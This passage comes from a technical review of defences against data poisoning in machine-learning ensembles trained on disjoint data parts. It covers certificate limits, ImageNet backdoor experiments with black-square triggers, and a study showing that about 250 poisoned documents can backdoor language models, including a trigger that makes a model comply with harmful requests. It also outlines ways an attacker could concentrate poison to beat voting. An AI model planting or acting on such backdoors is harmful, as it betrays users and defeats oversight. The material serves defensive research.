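| 25% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

Risk-based parts score half a percentage point lower than random parts when nobody attacks, and one to three points higher when the attacker flips 10% to 25% of the labels. Performance collapses after 25% because voting reinforces the error once most ones carry the wrong label. The training set contains 6,742 ones, so flipping 25% of all labels relabels 48% of them as sevens, and flipping 30% relabels 58%.

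The second task was recognizing malware from images of a program's activity, with the training data split into five parts. With 15% of labels flipped, 93.3% of predictions were the same as without the attack, compared with 80.9% when the data was split at random. Mauri and colleagues call this figure certified accuracy, but they measured it against only one attack, so it proves nothing about others. The attacker also chose points with the same kind of linear model that the defender used to estimate risk, which helps the defence.

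### Spreading poison or concentrating it

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question the assumption behind both hashing and anti-clustering that spreading poison evenly helps the defender. Their method gives each training point a risk value based on up to three indicators: how close the point is to the boundary between the classes, whether its neighbours have the same label, and whether it lies nearer to the other class than to its own. Unlike defences that look only for outliers, these indicators can detect a flipped label on a point with ordinary features.

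The defender can then divide the points with each risk value evenly among the models. Alternatively, the defender can use a sink, which sends all the points with the highest risk to the first model and divides the rest evenly.

Bena and colleagues tested ensembles of 3 to 33 decision trees on Musk2 and Spambase, using two attacks against a single class with budgets of 2% to 11%. *New Paper Accepted* (Bena, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that the attacks mainly lowered recall, the share of a class's members that the model finds. The group also tried an oracle version, which is given the exact set of poisoned points and assigns a high risk only to those. It did well on Spambase but apparently not on Musk2, which Bena calls "a very weak dataset". According to the abstract, the experiments demonstrate the method's effectiveness, but Bena does not say in the summary whether even distribution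 or the sink worked better.

A worked example shows what the answer should depend on. Suppose a defender has nine trees and 1,800 training emails, of which 90 are poisoned, and knows which ones they are. Each tree receives 190 of the clean emails. Even distribution adds ten poisoned emails to each tree, while the sink adds all 90 to the first. Suppose also that every tree would classify some new email correctly without poison, and that it takes the same number of poisoned emails to change any tree's vote:

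| Poisoned emails needed to change one vote | Correct votes, even distribution | Correct votes, sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 10 | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 11 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 90 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 91 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

If poisoned points are spread evenly across the trees, no tree fails until each has received enough of them, and then all the trees fail at once. Sending all the poisoned points to a single tree loses at most one vote, however sensitive the trees are. Certificates for ensembles trained on disjoint parts of the data assume that one poisoned point is enough to change a vote, and under that assumption an even spread is the worst arrangement for the defender.

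A defender who knew exactly which 90 emails were poisoned could delete them, so the sink is only useful when the risk estimate is unreliable. If the estimate identifies 63 of the 90 and the defender spreads the other 27 evenly across all nine trees, the first tree gets 66 poisoned emails and the others get three each. If it takes four poisoned emails to change a tree's vote, the ensemble is still correct by 8 votes to 1, but if three are enough, all nine trees are wrong.

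False alarms also do harm. If the defender also sends 300 clean emails to the sink, each of the other eight trees trains on about 157 clean emails instead of 190. The missing emails are the borderline cases, which are the most useful for learning where the boundary lies. Sending them to the sink is still less harmful than deleting them, because the first tree trains on them and votes.

### Why risk-based assignment loses the certificate

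The simple certificate for disjoint parts requires each point's placement to depend on that point alone, so that one change to the data affects one model. A risk score computed from the untrusted training set does not meet this requirement. An attacker who inserts one email beside a group of genuine ones with the opposite label may raise the whole group's risk and send the group to the sink. In the method by Mauri and colleagues, one new point can shift the boundary and change the risk of many others, and anti-clustering may then rearrange all the parts. Flipping a label can do the same, because the boundary depends on the labels.

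Assigning points to trees in turn also breaks the rule, even if no risk score changes. One email inserted at the front of the order moves all the others with the same risk value to the next tree, as in the earlier example of sorted images. Mauri and colleagues cite Levine and Feizi's formula as a lower bound on the number of flips an ensemble can withstand, but the formula doesn't cover parts that the defender recomputes from the poisoned labels.

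The method by Anisetti and colleagues only partly has this problem. It hashes each point into a group, then deals each group's members out to the forests in turn, so that every forest receives the same amount of data. Inserting a point can therefore move others to different forests. But the hash uses only the features, so flipping a label moves no points as long as the dealing order also ignores the labels. In that case, the certificate for up to ten flips would still hold if training were deterministic.

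A defender could combine a sink with a certificate by computing each email's risk score from only that email and a separate, trusted data set. Emails above a fixed threshold would go to the first tree, and a hash would assign the others. One insertion or deletion would then affect only one tree, as with ordinary disjoint parts. The certificate would be no larger for the same vote, but poisoned emails above the threshold could change only one tree's vote, however many there were.

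## Backdoor attacks on ensembles trained on ImageNet

Most of the image classifiers described so far were trained on no more than 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Wang and Feizi used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. They tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains one model on each disjoint part of the data. To see how much protection remains when the guarantee no longer applies, they attacked the ensembles with far more poisoned images than any certificate could cover.

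### The cost in accuracy

A single model trained on all the data classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. Dividing the data lowered this figure sharply:

| Parts (m) | Images per model | Images per class and model | Clean accuracy | Most insertions a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 1,281 | 52.53% | 0 |
| 3 | about 427,000 | 427 | 35.92% | 1 |
| 16 | about 80,000 | 80 | 18.29% | 7 |

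The last column is calculated from the formula for disjoint parts, assuming a unanimous vote and a rival class that wins ties. Altering an image counts as two changes, so an ensemble with three parts can't certify a prediction against even one altered image, yet it loses 16.6 percentage points of accuracy. With 16 parts, the ensemble can certify a prediction against at most three altered images, and it misclassifies more than four out of five ordinary test images.

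### How many models the data can support

Wang and Feizi propose calculating the largest usable number of models by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples the task needs. They call the result the data-to-complexity ratio. With 50 images per model for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, the ratios are 1,200 and 50, which match the numbers of models Levine and Feizi used.

ImageNet has 21 times as many images as MNIST, but it supports far fewer models because the task is much harder. With the data split into 16 parts, each model sees 80 images per class. The CIFAR-10 ensemble of 50 models reached a clean accuracy of 70% with 100 images per class, but its models had only ten classes to tell apart.

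The number of examples a task needs depends on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. Splitting the data into three parts already lowers accuracy by almost a third compared with the single model, so for a defender who can't accept that loss, the ratio is below three. A larger collection would help only if the task stayed the same, because adding new classes would increase the number of examples needed.

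The same ratio appears in the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues. If the conjecture holds, a better defence on ImageNet would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples rather than from a different way of dividing the data.

### Training gets faster, prediction slower

Each training image goes to only one model, so training 16 models on 16 parts takes about as many passes through a network as training one model on everything. Wang and Feizi also make the networks narrower by giving each layer fewer channels. A layer's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so a network a quarter as wide does about a sixteenth of the arithmetic per image. This makes the whole ensemble faster to train than one full-width network.

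Prediction took longer with sixteen quarter-width networks than with one full-width network, even though both require about the same amount of arithmetic. This is probably because a graphics processor handles one large network more efficiently than many small ones. Prediction time matters more than training time for a service that trains once and then classifies millions of pictures.

### Black squares on training images

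Wang and Feizi tested backdoor attacks of a simple kind. The attacker picks training images at random, puts a black square on each of them and relabels them as class 0, the first of the 1,000 classes. The square is the trigger. They tried a large square and one that covered a single pixel:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Average per part | Attack success, one model | Attack success, ensemble |
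|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 | 0.0025% | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% (16 models) |
| Large square | 1,281 | 0.1% | 80 | 99.49% | 99.00% (16 models) |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 0.1% | 183 | 67.36% | 1.91% (7 models) |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 0.3% | 549 | 80.89% | 29.08% (7 models) |

Altering 32 of the 1.28 million training images is enough to give an attacker control of a single model on most images that carry the large square. That is already about ten times as many altered images as a certificate for 16 models can cover. A certificate for seven models can cover only one altered image, yet the 1,281 images with the one-pixel trigger had almost no effect on the ensemble of seven.

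Isolation, the mechanism behind the certificates, can't explain these results. If 32 images are randomly assigned to 16 parts, about 14 parts receive at least one. If a single poisoned image were enough to control a model, as the proof assumes, the attacker would control about 14 of the 16 votes and the attack would almost always succeed. The measured success rate was 22.51%, so most models trained on one or two images with black squares did not learn the backdoor.

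### Poisoning overfitting

Wang and Feizi attribute this to what they call poisoning overfitting, meaning that when the poisoned fraction is fixed, an attack is less effective on a smaller training set. Overfitting normally means that a model memorizes its training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. A backdoor is also a rule the model has to learn, in this case that a black square means class 0 whatever else the picture shows. A model that sees the square on only two pictures can memorize them instead of learning the rule, and then the square doesn't change how it classifies new pictures.

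Randomly dividing the training data leaves the fraction of poisoned images in each part almost unchanged but reduces their number. In the test with seven models, each part contained 183 poisoned images instead of 1,281. The results suggest that this number matters a great deal. If only the fraction mattered, every model in the ensemble would be as easy to fool as the single model, and voting would help little.

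The vote then widens the gap. Suppose that a triggered image fools each of seven models independently with the same probability, and that the attacker needs four votes:

| Chance of fooling one model | Chance of fooling the ensemble |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 97% |

Under these assumptions, the ensemble's measured attack success rates of 1.91% and 29.08% correspond to about 17% and 40% for each model. With 1,281 poisoned images, training on a smaller set would have lowered the attack's success from 67% to about 17%, and voting would have lowered it to 2%. With 3,843 images, training on a smaller set would have lowered it from 81% to 40%, and voting to 29%. Real models make overlapping mistakes, so the exact split between the two effects is uncertain, but the table shows that the protection disappears so quickly because voting helps the attacker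 once each model is fooled more than half of the time.

Bagging with full-size replicates gets none of this benefit, because each replicate has, on average, the same number and fraction of poisoned points as the original training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors against several ordinary classifiers, including random forests, whose trees normally train on such replicates. On MNIST, the attack on the random forest succeeded for every triggered image at all three poisoning rates, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal. This doesn't show that disjoint parts would have done better. At the highest rate tested, 20%, every part of 50 images would contain about ten poisoned ones.

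### Where the protection ends

With the large square trigger, 1,281 poisoned images put about 80 in each of the 16 parts. This is more than the 32 that fooled the single model 70% of the time, and the ensemble was fooled almost as often as the single model. With the one-pixel trigger, the ensemble kept part of its advantage. Even 549 poisoned images per part is far fewer than the 1,281 it took to fool the single model 67% of the time.

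These four comparisons fit a simple account in which a model learns a trigger once it has seen enough examples of it, roughly regardless of how many clean images it also sees. A more conspicuous trigger needs fewer examples. The attacker has to supply enough examples for each of several models, so the number of poisoned images needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of parts. An attacker who can insert that many still defeats the ensemble, and the defender has no certificate showing how many that is.

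The attacker also chooses the trigger, and nearly all of the ensemble's success in these tests was against attacks that used either very few images or a one-pixel trigger. When the attacker can put a large square on 0.1% of the training images and on the test image, using 16 models instead of one lowers the attack's success rate by only half a percentage point. A defender has more reason to rely on the ensemble if a person also inspects the images, because the defender can then expect inconspicuous triggers.

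*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different setting, with the training data split into 15 parts. The share of targeted misclassifications stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the training data poisoned, then rose with each further increase, reaching 28% when 40% was poisoned. Accuracy stayed at around 80%, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have seen little sign of the attack. The paper attributes the rise to the small number of parts. Using more parts would put fewer poisoned samples in each but leave their share unchanged, so it would help only to the extent that the number of poisoned samples matters. It would also give each model less clean data.

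The poisoning rates there are more than a hundred times those at which the large square trigger defeated the ImageNet ensemble, so there is evidently no general percentage below which voting is safe. A defender would have to plant test triggers in a copy of the data, train the ensemble on it and measure the attack's success rate, and the result would apply only to the triggers tested.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

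Evidence from language models strongly supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

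Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and to produce gibberish after it. The group scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random through the training text and measured how much the trigger increased the output's perplexity, the standard measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

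The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Because model size and data size grew together in this series, the group also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The amount of clean text still made little difference.

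A second series of experiments continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The trigger there made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack.

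This is consistent with Wang and Feizi. One group finds that attacks get easier as training sets grow, and the other finds that they get weaker as training sets shrink, which is the same relationship. If an attack needs about 250 poisoned documents regardless of the collection's size, poisoning a fixed fraction of a large collection supplies enough of them, but poisoning the same fraction of a small one may not.

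Souly and colleagues did not test ensembles, so this is an inference from their results. If a defender divided the largest model's 260 billion training tokens into ten parts, each part would have 26 billion tokens, the right amount for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a size within the range they tested. An attacker who inserted 250 documents would then put about 25 into each part, far fewer than the 100 that failed in their tests. Putting 250 into every part would take 2,500 documents. Putting 250 into only six parts would take about 1,500, if the attacker could steer them there.

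So an attacker should need six to ten times as many poisoned documents to backdoor the ensemble. But 2,500 documents are still only 0.0016% of the training text, and writing them takes little effort. The defender, on the other hand, has to replace one model with 13 billion parameters by ten with 1.3 billion each, and combine their votes for every token they generate. These are large drawbacks for a defence that so few documents can overcome. The defence looks more worthwhile in fields where each poisoned example is difficult or risky to submit, for example because a person has to do so under a verified identity.

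Souly and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for poisoning overfitting, although they don't apply it to ensembles. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison. A model in an ensemble trains on a smaller set and, with the same number of passes, takes fewer steps. Two poisoned images can influence only two steps per pass, while 32 scattered through the full training set can influence 32. If this is right, a defender who trains each model for more passes to compensate for having less data would also give the poison more opportunities to take effect.

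### Rare examples that aren't poison

A learning method can't always distinguish a poisoned pattern from a genuine but rare one. Suppose ImageNet contains 32 pictures of wolves in deep snow at night. After division into 16 parts, each model trains on about two of these pictures and about two of the 32 images with black squares. The models that memorize the squares without learning a rule may do the same with the wolves. The ensemble would resist the attack and misclassify wolves at night for the same reason.

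In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2022), Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues compared several poisoning defences on robustness and on whether they make the model worse for particular groups within the data. They proposed a new metric for the second effect. Many of the defences improved robustness but reduced fairness between groups. A later version of the study, published under the same title in 2023, adapts a fairness metric and reaches the same conclusion.

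The finding covers different types of defence, including those that try to identify and remove poisoned samples, so it isn't specific to voting. If an ensemble stopped recognising a group as small as the wolves, which make up 0.0025% of the data, its overall accuracy would hardly change. A defender would have to measure accuracy for each group that matters, with and without dividing the training data into parts.

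### Attacks built for the ensemble

The attacker in Wang and Feizi's experiments used the same random images against one model and against many. Wang and Feizi did not test attacks that avoid poisoning overfitting, which they leave to future work, so the low attack success rates they report are for a fairly naive attacker.

With seven models, four votes make a majority, so an attacker who knows the hash function could strengthen the attack by putting all 3,843 one-pixel images into four parts. Each of those parts would then contain about 960 of them instead of 549. Hashing with secret random weights, as described earlier, would prevent this.

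Low accuracy also helps the attacker, because a class can win without a majority. Suppose the 16 models classify a picture of a cat, five of them vote for the right breed, and the other 11 each choose a different class. If the trigger switches three of the five correct votes to class 0, the attacker's target, class 0 beats the right breed by three votes to two. An ensemble with a clean accuracy of 18% will often be this divided. Targeting class 0 gave the attacker in these tests a further advantage, because class 0 wins every tie under Levine and Feizi's rule.

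An attacker could also try to design poisoned images that teach a model the trigger in two examples instead of 30. The large square and the single pixel differ greatly in how many examples a model needs. The voting scheme does not stop an attacker from reducing that number to one, which the certificate already assumes is enough.

An ordinary certificate also doesn't rule out errors that the trigger would cause without any poisoning, such as by covering the cat's face. Joint certificates, such as those in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), cover changes to both the training data and the test input. Rose and Oprea describe a version by Saxena and colleagues based on disjoint parts. It adds noise to the test input but not to the training data, so the defender can train the models once and reuse them for any number of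 certificates. The defender still has to divide the data into parts, which causes most of the accuracy loss on ImageNet.
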